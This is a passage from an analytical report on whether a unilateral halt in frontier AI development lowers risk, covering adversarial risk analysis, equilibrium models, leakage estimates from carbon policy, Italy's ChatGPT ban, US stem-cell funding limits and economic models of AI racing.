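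A worst-case rule gives odd results when the government has to choose between two dangers. If the rival always does its worst, it adds 14 points to both columns, so the totals are 24 without the halt and 19 with it. The halt comes out 5 points better, as in the fixed-hazard estimate, because the rival's number cancels out again. The 4-point loss calculated earlier came from assuming the worst about the rival under the halt while leaving it at 5 points otherwise. Opponents of a halt can fairly call 14 points the worst reaction to it, but they should say that they are comparing a worst case with an average.

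Two columns of probabilities would hide how the third move in the tree affects the rival's choice. Suppose the government announces that it will lift the halt at once if the rival speeds up. The rival would then gain no more from speeding up than it would without a halt, so the chance that it does so falls back to 25%. Total risk would average 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 24 = 11.25 points, below the 13 for an unconditional halt.

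But solving the tree backwards shows that a government that wants the lowest risk would not carry out this plan. Once the rival has sped up, keeping the halt means 19 points of risk and lifting it means 24. A rival that works this out has no reason to believe the announcement. The conditional halt beats the plain one only if the government can bind itself in advance, for example with a law that ends the halt automatically.

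### Simulating a choice when the adversary's aims are uncertain

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, addresses the problem of relying on a single best guess about the adversary. In adversarial risk analysis, the adversary still picks the option that suits him best, but the analyst doesn't know exactly what he wants or believes, so she lists the possibilities and gives each a probability. A computer draws one possibility at random according to those probabilities, works out what an adversary like that would do, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which he attacks is her probability of an attack.

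The probability comes from the defender's ignorance about the attacker, so she need not assume that he chooses at random. Rios and Rios Insua criticise an earlier shortcut that gave each attack a probability in proportion to its value to the attacker. If one attack is worth 60 to him and another 40, the shortcut makes them 60% and 40% likely, although an attacker who maximises his expected gain would always choose the first.

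In the halt example, suppose the analyst thinks the rival's net gain from speeding up is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to 2 without the halt, and anywhere from −4 to 4 with it. The rival speeds up if the gain is above zero, which is true of a quarter of the first range and half of the second. These are the same 25% and 50% that the experts supplied earlier, so the totals are again 15 and 13, but someone who disagrees can now say which part of the reasoning is wrong.

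The width of the ranges, which reflects the analyst's uncertainty, is one thing to question. The table below varies the width but keeps the midpoints at −2 and 0, so the halt always makes speeding up more attractive by the same amount.

| Rival's gain without the halt | Rival's gain with the halt | Chance it speeds up, without → with | Total risk, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | −1 to 1 | 0% → 50% | 12 → 13 |
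| −6 to 2 | −4 to 4 | 25% → 50% | 15 → 13 |
| −10 to 6 | −8 to 8 | 37.5% → 50% | 16.5 → 13 |

The halt lowers risk only if the ranges extend more than 2.4 either side of their midpoints. The less the analyst knows about the rival, the wider her ranges and the better the halt looks, because wide ranges raise the estimated chance that the rival speeds up even without a halt. An analyst who widened her ranges out of modesty would strengthen the case for the halt without any new evidence in its favour, so she should report how the answer changes with the width.

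The main example in Rios and Rios Insua's paper is a government (the defender) deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The defender scores each outcome, with higher scores being better. Using marshals scores 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Going without them is cheaper, so it scores 100 if no hijacking succeeds and 10 if one does. The defender thinks a hijacking attempt has a 10% chance of success with marshals on board and an 80% chance without them.

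She believes there may be two kinds of terrorist. The first, with 80% probability, can analyse her decision as she does. She knows less about how the second reasons but thinks he puts the chance of marshals at about 75%. In 10,000 draws for each, the first attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%. Weighting these by the probability of each kind gives a 75% chance of an attempt, and using marshals scores 74.0, against 45.9 for going without them.

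The break-even calculation shows that she could have been much less precise. If the probability of an attack is a, marshals score 80 − 8a and going without scores 100 − 72a, so marshals are better whenever a is above about 31%. Even if every terrorist were of the second kind, a 39% probability would be enough to justify marshals. A government that calculated the break-even point first could have skipped most of the simulation, unless it had reason to think attempts were much rarer.

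The terrorists in this example can't see whether she has chosen marshals, so the same 75% applies to both options, but a rival can see a halt. When the adversary can observe the choice, Rios and Rios Insua run the simulation separately for each option, which yields a response function. They also mention a version of the defender–attacker–defender tree for a shipowner managing the risk from pirates in the Gulf of Aden.

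When the adversary can't see the defender's choice, his decision depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua would have the analyst model as many levels of this reasoning as her information allows. In the marshals example, she has no idea what the first kind of terrorist thinks she believes about him, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She should then vary that guess. If the recommendation changes, she needs better intelligence before relying on it.

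A visible policy can also give away information. In another of the paper's examples, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and the attacker doesn't know the division. She believes that he overestimates the defences at Site 1, and he will see any resources she moves. If both sides knew everything, she would leave the resources where they were, and an attack would fail half the time. In the simulation, however, her best choice is to move 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker still expects Site 2 to be weaker and strikes there with 94% probability, so by the paper's figures the attack fails about 63% of the time. If she moved much more, he would begin to suspect that Site 1 was now weaker.

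A halt might inform a rival in a similar way. If the rival had thought the leader was years from a dangerous system, an emergency halt would suggest that the leader was much closer. An analyst who considers only the head start the rival gains would miss this.

An adversarial risk analysis is only as good as its list of the adversary's possible aims. Rios and Rios Insua also assume that the adversary optimises, which may be false. They defend the assumption by citing research which finds that terrorists tend to use limited resources where they have a good chance of doing significant damage. They add that an analyst could substitute another model of the adversary's decisions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) likewise treats the opponent's type of strategic calculation as something the analyst can be uncertain about. If the adversary is a foreign ministry, for example, she might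 give some weight to the possibility that it will simply repeat last year's plan.

The computation also grows quickly. Rios and Rios Insua warn that real problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, would become intractable without approximations. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) reports that no general-purpose algorithm is known for models with many decision variables and outcomes more nuanced than success or failure. A model of one halt and one rival is small enough for a spreadsheet.

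### Solving the whole game

The most demanding method is to write down what every party wants and knows, and then look for an equilibrium. It settles the endless question of "what does he think that I think" by assuming *common knowledge*, which means that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. When the sides have secrets, game theorists use Harsanyi's idea that each player has a *type*, such as a patient or an impatient rival. Only that player knows its type, but all the players agree on how likely each type is.

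Rios and Rios Insua consider even this weaker assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism, because opponents would have to reveal beliefs about each other that they are trying to conceal. It may be more realistic for two companies that have watched each other for years, though neither will know how much the other values being first.

An equilibrium has the advantage that each party's expectations match the others' plans. An analyst who estimates each party separately can easily end up with a government that plans to lift the halt after six months and a rival that expects it to last a year. Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, survey the field's methods and treat adversarial risk analysis, equilibrium models and simple scoring systems as successive approximations to one Bayesian ideal. Each approximation adds assumptions that users have to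 check against their own case. An equilibrium assumes that the parties predict one another correctly.

Even when that holds, the calculation may not give a single answer. Suppose the rival's 14 or 2 points come from two foreign firms, each contributing 7 if it speeds up and 1 if it doesn't. Each firm finds speeding up more attractive if the other does too, because it fears being left behind. As before, the halt adds 2 to each firm's gain from speeding up.

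| | Firm's gain from speeding up if the other doesn't | Firm's gain if the other does | Equilibria | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the halt | −3 | −1 | Neither speeds up | 12 |
| With the halt | −1 | 1 | Neither speeds up | 7 |
| | | | Both speed up | 19 |
| | | | Each speeds up with a 50% chance | 13 |

Without the halt, rushing loses money whatever the other firm does, so neither firm rushes. Under the halt, staying careful is the best reply to a careful firm, and rushing is the best reply to a rushing one. Another equilibrium has each firm equally likely to do either, but it is fragile, because a firm that comes to think the other is even slightly more likely to rush will rush too.

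The same halt therefore lowers risk by 5 points, raises it by 1 or raises it by 7, and the firms behave rationally in all three cases. Rios and Rios Insua note that there may be no unambiguous way to choose among several equilibria. An analyst should report all of them, because reporting only the careful one would make the halt look safe and reporting only the rush would make it look reckless.

The National Research Council also found practical drawbacks when it compared methods in 2008. Game theory did not yet offer a way to choose a whole portfolio of defences, which the Council considered essential for managing risk, and nobody knew how long the computation would take for realistically large problems.

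If she sets the fragile equilibrium aside, she can still put a probability on each of the other two. The halt is then worse than doing nothing if the chance that both firms rush is more than 5 in 12, or about 42%. She has to estimate that chance from evidence about the firms, such as whether they have matched each other's launches before and whether either believes the other's promises about testing. The game doesn't determine it, because both outcomes are equilibria.

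## Estimating how much risky development moves elsewhere

A halt can change how fast rivals work, and it can also move some of the leader's own work elsewhere. Analysts have to estimate how much of the stopped work moves this way. Climate economists have spent decades trying to make the same kind of estimate for carbon emissions.

### The leakage rate

Suppose a country taxes carbon and its steelworks cut their emissions by 100 tonnes. Foreign steelworks that pay no tax win some of their customers and emit 30 tonnes more. The *leakage rate* is then 30%. It equals

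rise in activity elsewhere ÷ fall in activity at home.

The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, uses this definition for carbon dioxide. World emissions in the example still fall by 70 tonnes. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that a policy with such a leakage rate can do significant good and still fail politically if people argue only about the amount that leaks.

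At a leakage rate of 100%, the policy only moves the emissions, and above 100% it does net harm. The IPCC cites a model by Babiker that gave rates from 25% to 130%, depending on its assumptions. The high rates came from assuming that larger producers have lower costs, that firms in energy-intensive industries act strategically, and that buyers don't care whose product they get. The IPCC notes that such results are unlikely for carbon under real-world conditions. But the first two assumptions describe AI development fairly well, because training a model costs the same however many people use it, and a few large developers watch each other closely.

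Leakage can also happen without any factory moving. The German environment agency's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) describes how a country that burns less fuel may push down the world price, so that other countries burn more. Something similar could happen in AI if a halted developer stops renting computing power and its competitors rent it instead, perhaps at a lower price.

### Why forecasts and measurements disagree

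*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. In 25 studies that used models to predict leakage, estimates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions also fell elsewhere, for example because cleaner technology spread.) In studies that measured what happened after a scheme began, the pooled effect on international trade was close to zero and not statistically significant, but firms shifted investment towards places without a scheme.

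Part of the gap between forecast and measured leakage arises because governments soften a policy before they enact it. The European Union gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free, so researchers who looked for lost trade were studying a milder policy than a simple carbon-price model assumes. Measurements also miss some leakage because they usually compare regulated firms or regions with unregulated ones, which can't reveal the effect on the whole economy. A recession can hide or imitate a policy's effect. Many models, meanwhile, assume that capital can't move between countries, which rules out the kind of leakage with the clearest measured evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the high forecasts because the measurements are low.

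Carbon prices explained little of the variation. Chen and colleagues found that investment moved away from China's pilot schemes even though permits there averaged only about $5 a tonne. Coverage mattered more. In the models, covering a further 10% of the world's emissions cut the leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. One study they cite estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts, because much production could no longer escape the rule by moving there.

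The 27% figure mostly describes heavy industry and power generation, so it is a poor guide for AI. How easily an activity can move is a better one. In a model of California's scheme, leakage was 45%, largely because electricity crosses state lines by wire. AI services cross borders at least as easily, so their users may switch to suppliers elsewhere more readily than cement buyers would. A large data centre, however, is about as hard to move as a cement works.

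### Users who got around a ban

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that OpenAI was collecting personal data unlawfully through ChatGPT. According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024), Italians then had no normal access to the chatbot from 31 March to 28 April. The ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had nothing like it, so researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans before and after it.

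The best-known result, which its authors have since replaced, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Output here meant publishing a finished version of software, which users did on only about 2.4% of days. The ban cut that figure by 1.2 percentage points among users who listed an employer or other organisation, but their total activity on the site didn't change significantly.

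Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant effect on output overall. The margin of error on the main measure runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. Less experienced programmers produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones resolved fewer bug reports and similar tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead estimated an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the ban.

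Even if these studies agreed, output would be an indirect measure of leakage. A small fall in output could mean that most programmers got around the ban, or that ChatGPT in early 2023 didn't help them much.

There is more direct evidence that people looked for ways around Italy's ChatGPT ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on an index that runs to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate they would otherwise have been. The effect faded over the next three days, which could mean that people had found a way in or that they had given up. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Bolici and colleagues found that many of the fastest-rising searches linked to ChatGPT were about VPNs.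 "PizzaGPT", a substitute chatbot, was also among them.

These search figures can't be turned into a leakage rate, because a search doesn't show that someone logged in, and the figures cover everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT. But the ban clearly constrained some users. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked financial analysts' reports for AI-written text. Italian analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. A student at home could get around the ban in minutes, but an analyst at a bank perhaps couldn't, so a single rate for all users would hide differences that a regulator needs to know about.

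The ban also shows why it matters where users go. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN used the same model with the same refusals, so any danger from misuse stayed about the same. The privacy risk that worried the authority returned, and a free VPN may have added another.

### Research that moved, and research that didn't

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists could still get federal money to study some existing cell lines (cultures that keep growing in the laboratory), but not lines created after the announcement. Research with state or private money remained legal. Many scientists expected the field to move abroad.

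*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examined how the 2001 US limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research affected American output. It tracked later papers that cited the field's founding work and compared them with papers in RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy didn't affect. American output was 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities found other funding, and some Americans worked with foreign partners.

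*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers in the field up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. The United States produced 34% of the papers, the same as its share in RNA interference and more than its 29% share in other stem-cell research. Within the country, work shifted towards states that funded it, and California produced 30% of American papers. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields.

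The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because few papers appeared in the years when Furman and colleagues found the shortfall, so it hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. The American trend also depends on how the field is defined. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, found that the American contribution stayed at the same high level over the decade. They had earlier suggested that it seems to decline if the field includes every paper that cites the 1998 breakthrough, but holds steady if only papers that derive or use the cells are counted.

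The policy had its clearest effect on the work it targeted, deriving new cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that the American share of papers on derivation fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while the shares of China and the United Kingdom each rose 16.7 percentage points and South Korea's rose 8.3. These shares are based on very few papers. Moon and Cho found only 94 on derivation in eleven years, and their percentages are consistent with five American entries out of 36 in the later period and perhaps two out of eight in the earlier one. If so, the number of American papers rose even as the share fell.

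Other countries' share of publications can rise even when no work moves to them, so it is a poor measure of leakage. Suppose the United States publishes 30 papers out of 100, a policy cuts its output to 15, and everyone else still publishes 70. The others' share rises from 70% to 82%, although the leakage rate is zero. To calculate leakage, an analyst needs counts of papers and an estimate of what the others would have published without the policy.

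Still, the case is a useful warning for a halt. The policy cut off one source of money and left the activity legal, so much of the work could continue at home. In countries such as Germany and Japan, where law or custom restricted the research more broadly, scientists wrote 11% of the stem-cell papers, compared with 25–28% in the comparison fields. Yet Moon and Cho found that German researchers still matched Sweden's in derivation, despite Sweden's permissive rules, by working with foreign partners. A developer under a halt could similarly train its next model with a partner abroad, unless the rule covers the company's work everywhere.

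### Products withheld from the European Union

Since 2024, AI companies have kept some products out of the European Union and blamed its rules. In June 2024 Apple said EU users would not get Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, that year because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. Apple brought the features to iPhones there in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming Llama models that handle images as well as text out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

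Both companies had reasons to blame the rules, so their explanations are weak evidence of how much the rules mattered. The announcements do show that a large developer will give up European customers, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence about leakage, because Meta was going to build the same model anyway. Withholding a product in one place lowers use there without necessarily increasing development elsewhere.

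### Whether clear rules attract investment

Abiri (2025) claims in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. If a halt had the same effect, the analyst would have to count investment arriving as well as leaving.

The essay cites a 2020 working paper by Cornelli and colleagues, which linked a *regulatory sandbox* to 15% more funding for financial technology firms. A sandbox lets chosen firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Investors may well value a regulator's help in getting a product to market, but a halt keeps the product off the market. Abiri also cites a report by the data company PitchBook that European AI investment grew by 80%. That figure has no comparison group, and investors were putting a lot of money into AI in many countries. The report covers the end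 of 2024, when most of the duties in the EU's AI Act did not yet apply.

The measured evidence on carbon schemes points the other way, since firms moved investment away from them. Both findings can be true if investors like rules that clear a path to market and dislike rules that add costs. A halt adds costs, so a cautious analyst would assume it attracts no new investment. A standing licensing system with predictable tests might attract some, but that would have to be measured against a proper comparison.

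### From displaced work to displaced risk

The share of risk that moves elsewhere depends on both how much work moves and how dangerous that work is at its new host. If the work moves to a developer with weaker safeguards, each unit of it may be more dangerous. It can also become safer, for example if the leader's engineers join a company that tests more thoroughly, or if the new host is too far behind to build anything very dangerous. If L is the share of the halted work that moves and k is the danger of each unit at the new host relative to the leader, the share of the removed risk that reappears is L × k.

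In the running example, the halt removes 6 points of risk at the leader and costs 1 point in delay. With no other reaction, its net benefit is

6 − 1 − 6Lk = 5 − 6Lk.

The halt therefore pays unless more than five-sixths of the removed risk, about 83%, reappears elsewhere. The share of the *work* that has to move depends on the host:

| Danger at the new host, compared with the leader | Share of the work that must move for the halt to break even |
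|---|---|
| Half as dangerous | 167% |
| Equally dangerous | 83% |
| Twice as dangerous | 42% |
| Three times as dangerous | 28% |
| Five times as dangerous | 17% |

Five-sixths is a comfortable margin if the host is as careful as the leader. Even the carbon models' average of 27% would bring back only 1.6 points and leave a benefit of 3.4. But if the work went to a developer three times as dangerous, the same 27% would cancel nearly all of the benefit. In the top row, the halt could do more harm than good only if the host did more new work than the leader had stopped.

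An analyst can improve the estimate by treating users, staff, capital and training runs separately, because they move at different speeds. Users can switch to a service elsewhere in an afternoon. Staff have to find jobs and perhaps get visas, and they take knowledge with them. Investors can redirect money quickly, but building a data centre takes time. A training run needs staff, money and many advanced chips in one place, and export controls may restrict where those chips can go. In a one-year halt, most of the early leakage may therefore come from users switching services, while the greater danger may come from training runs that move.

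Suppose that 4 of the 6 points come from training and testing new models and 2 from the public using them. The other figures are also invented:

| What the halt stops | Risk removed | Share that moves | Danger at the new host | Risk that reappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 4 | 20% | Twice the leader's | 1.6 |
| Public use | 2 | 60% | Same as the leader's | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **6** | | | **2.8** |

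About 47% of the risk the halt removes reappears elsewhere, but the halt still lowers total risk by 2.2 points. If every user moved, the benefit would shrink only to 1.4 points. If the developers who took over training were five times as dangerous as the leader, the halt would raise total risk by 0.2 points. So the analyst should focus on finding out who could take over training and how carefully they work, although users' workarounds are much easier to observe.

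These thresholds assume that nobody reacts in any other way. The experts earlier estimated that the halt would raise the rival's contribution from 5 points to 8 by making the rival more likely to speed up. That leaves a benefit of 2 points before any displacement, so the halt would have no net benefit once a third of the removed risk reappeared elsewhere. Before using that lower threshold, the analyst has to ask the experts whether the 3-point increase already includes work done by the leader's former staff or paid for by its former customers.

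## Predicting how rival developers respond when one holds back

Economists have tried to predict how rivals in a race will respond, based on what developers stand to gain and lose. The experts in the running example thought a halt would make the rival more likely to speed up, but several of the economists' models suggest that rivals would slow down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model, showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. Each developer makes one final decision, so none can respond when a competitor slows down. Some later models include that response. They compare *unilateral restraint*, in which one developer slows or stops while the others have no duty to do the same, with a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor equally.

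### What a month's head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose what share of their own chips to use for making their AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Gan's model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months. In Gan's main case, a slower takeoff is safer because developers have more time to learn how to control AI before they reach each new level of capability.

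Gan calculates a developer's payoff by multiplying the chance that no catastrophe happens, a discount for arriving late, and the value of the business on arrival. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake. The value of the business is an amount B, which the developer keeps whoever leads the market, plus a prize Π for commercial leadership multiplied by the developer's chance of winning it. In the main case the prize is worth 3B, so a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning expects its business to be worth 2B.

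Arriving early makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much timing matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer that arrives a year before two rivals, who arrive at the same time as each other, wins 55% of the time.

The developer's *hurdle* is the reduction in danger that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up across developers as points do in the halt example. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. For a developer that is level with its two rivals, the hurdle comes from three steps:

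1. Arriving a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B it expects.
2. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, which makes 2.75%.
3. Only a third of the industry's hazard comes from its own models. If a month's delay by all three developers would cut the hazard by 0.03, a month's delay by this one cuts it by only 0.01. So it won't wait unless a month's delay across the industry would cut the hazard by more than 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083.

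For N developers and a monthly discount rate r, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. Here that is 3B out of 6B, or one half, and the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, which Gan rounds to 8.3% a month.

If a common rule holds every developer to the same research share, nobody gains a head start, and the industry counts all of the hazard it creates. The industry's hurdle is then r, or 0.25% a month, one thirty-third of a racing developer's. The rule that is jointly best for the three developers allows 0.06% of computing power for capability research. It stretches takeoff to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Gan chooses this rule by counting only the developers' own payoffs, so it doesn't reflect harm to everyone else or the benefits customers would get from faster progress.

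### One developer nearly stops

Now suppose only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%. Its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The second row of the table below shows what Gan's formula implies if the rivals ignore the slowdown. The other rows are Gan's own results.

| | Leader's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe |
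|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Leader slows, rivals ignore it | 0.06% | 50% | 61% |
| Leader slows, rivals react | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

Unilateral restraint reduces risk by about 27% as much as the common rule does. It falls short because the other two developers continue at close to full speed, not because of how they react, which lowers the risk by a further 4 points. Milder restraint has a similar result. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%.

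These figures imply that each rival's hazard falls by about 11%. If the rival in the halt example responded the same way, its contribution would fall from 5 points to about 4.5, and the halt would lower total risk by about 5.5 points. If its contribution instead rose to 8 points, as the experts estimated, the halt would lower total risk by only 2 points. Anyone who prefers the experts' estimate to Gan's would need to explain which of Gan's assumptions is wrong for this rival.

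One possible limitation is that Gan's developers learn nothing from each other. Real competitors may be *drafting*, which means advancing faster by building on a leader's models, methods, data and published ideas. If so, a leader that stops also slows its followers, and unilateral restraint does more good than Gan's 27%. Gan also considers an extreme case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research moves all of them towards the danger, so they all choose the slow pace of the common rule without being forced to. Real releases are delayed and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

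A pledge by all three to keep to 0.06% would not last in the model, because each could still gain by speeding up. A binding rule can also fail if it doesn't limit speed. When Gan requires all developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% when a common rule on speed is added. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

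### When rivals would speed up instead

If the leader drops back, each rival becomes more likely to win, which has opposing effects on its incentive to speed up. A month's head start changes a rival's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so speed becomes more valuable when a three-way race becomes a two-way race. But a rival that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the same head start adds proportionally less to its stake.

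Gan shows that when one developer slows down slightly, the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two developers the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, with four it is 8 and with five it is 15. In a crowded race, therefore, slight restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up. Gan's main case has three developers and a prize of 3B, which puts it exactly on the boundary, so the rivals would ignore a slight slowdown.

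The threshold is different if one of three developers practically leaves the race. By the same formula, the other two then speed up only when the prize is worth less than B. The table shows how much a rival gains by arriving a month earlier, as a percentage of what it expects to have at the end, with κ fixed at 0.075.

| Size of the prize | Gain while all three race | Gain after one nearly stops | Rivals' reaction |
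|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.71% | 0.75% | Speed up |
| B | 1.25% | 1.25% | None |
| 3B | 2.50% | 2.25% | Slow down |
| 6B | 3.33% | 2.81% | Slow down |

In this model, a larger prize for leading in AI makes every developer race harder to begin with, but it also makes rivals more likely to slow down when the leader stops. People who fear that rivals will speed up instead often point to how enormous the prize would be. They need another reason, such as investors who will fund a rival only once it has a chance of coming first.

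### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeated the calculation with 25%. The hurdle for a racing developer then falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and a common rule cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Gan doesn't report what happens if only one developer slows down. Adding up the hazards as before, the risk would fall to about 18.5% if rivals didn't respond. They probably would barely respond, because the lower hurdle implies a much smaller κ. A year's head start would multiply a developer's odds of winning by only about 1.1 instead of 2.5, so the leader's restraint would hardly change anyone's chances.

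Gan warns that the numbers describe a scenario and "are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". The warning matters most for κ, which represents how much timing matters and which nobody has measured. Gan assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then calculated the κ that would make this their best choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ does so. Surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked to assume a rapid takeoff. The model also makes each developer choose one research share and keep it throughout, so a rival can't see whether the leader's restraint lasts before responding.

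The comparison between unilateral restraint and a common rule is more robust than the exact percentages. When three developers are equally dangerous, one can remove at most a third of the hazard by restraining itself, whatever the value of κ. A leader that accounts for more of the hazard can remove more, as in the halt example, where the leader contributes twice as much as the rival.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

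In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither defected. If the AI race were like this, a leader's restraint would not change what its rivals do, because racing would be their best choice anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, if one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Adding companies makes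 the race riskier because each then spends a larger share on speed.

This result depends on rivals believing the commitment, so a leader that only announces a slowdown shouldn't count on it. A company that expects the leader to be back at full speed next month has little reason to relax. In some cases in the model, companies also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A rival's public alarm about AI is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down if the leader did.

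In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can change speed at any moment and react to what they see. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness. It advances at a steady speed g, which is below the maximum speed of development. There is no risk while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both developers' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* along the threshold means advancing only as fast as safety does. Each developer's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a rate β.

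Racing instead of pacing makes capability grow faster by 1 − g. If both developers race, the profits of each therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A developer that paces while its rival races gives up more than that, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing rate does. In one of their examples α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

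| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium | What a leader can expect if it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing | The rival races on |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | The rival catches up, then either joins in pacing or races on |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing | The leader gains by pacing for a while even if the rival never slows |

None of these cases is a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is low, both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma, though the public that shares the risk might. When the hazard is high, a developer does better by pacing for a while than by always racing, even if its rival always races. In the middle range, racing is the best reply to a rival that will race whatever happens, but pacing is the best reply to one that will pace as long as the leader does. The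 developers then have a problem of trust, like the two small firms in the earlier example of a game with several equilibria. In this range, a leader's restraint can succeed if it changes what the rival expects.

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. The leader starts at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and slows to the speed of safety. The rival develops at full speed until it catches up, whether it will then join the leader in pacing or race past it. A burst of speed just after a slowdown therefore isn't evidence that restraint has failed. An analyst would learn more from what the rival does after it catches up.

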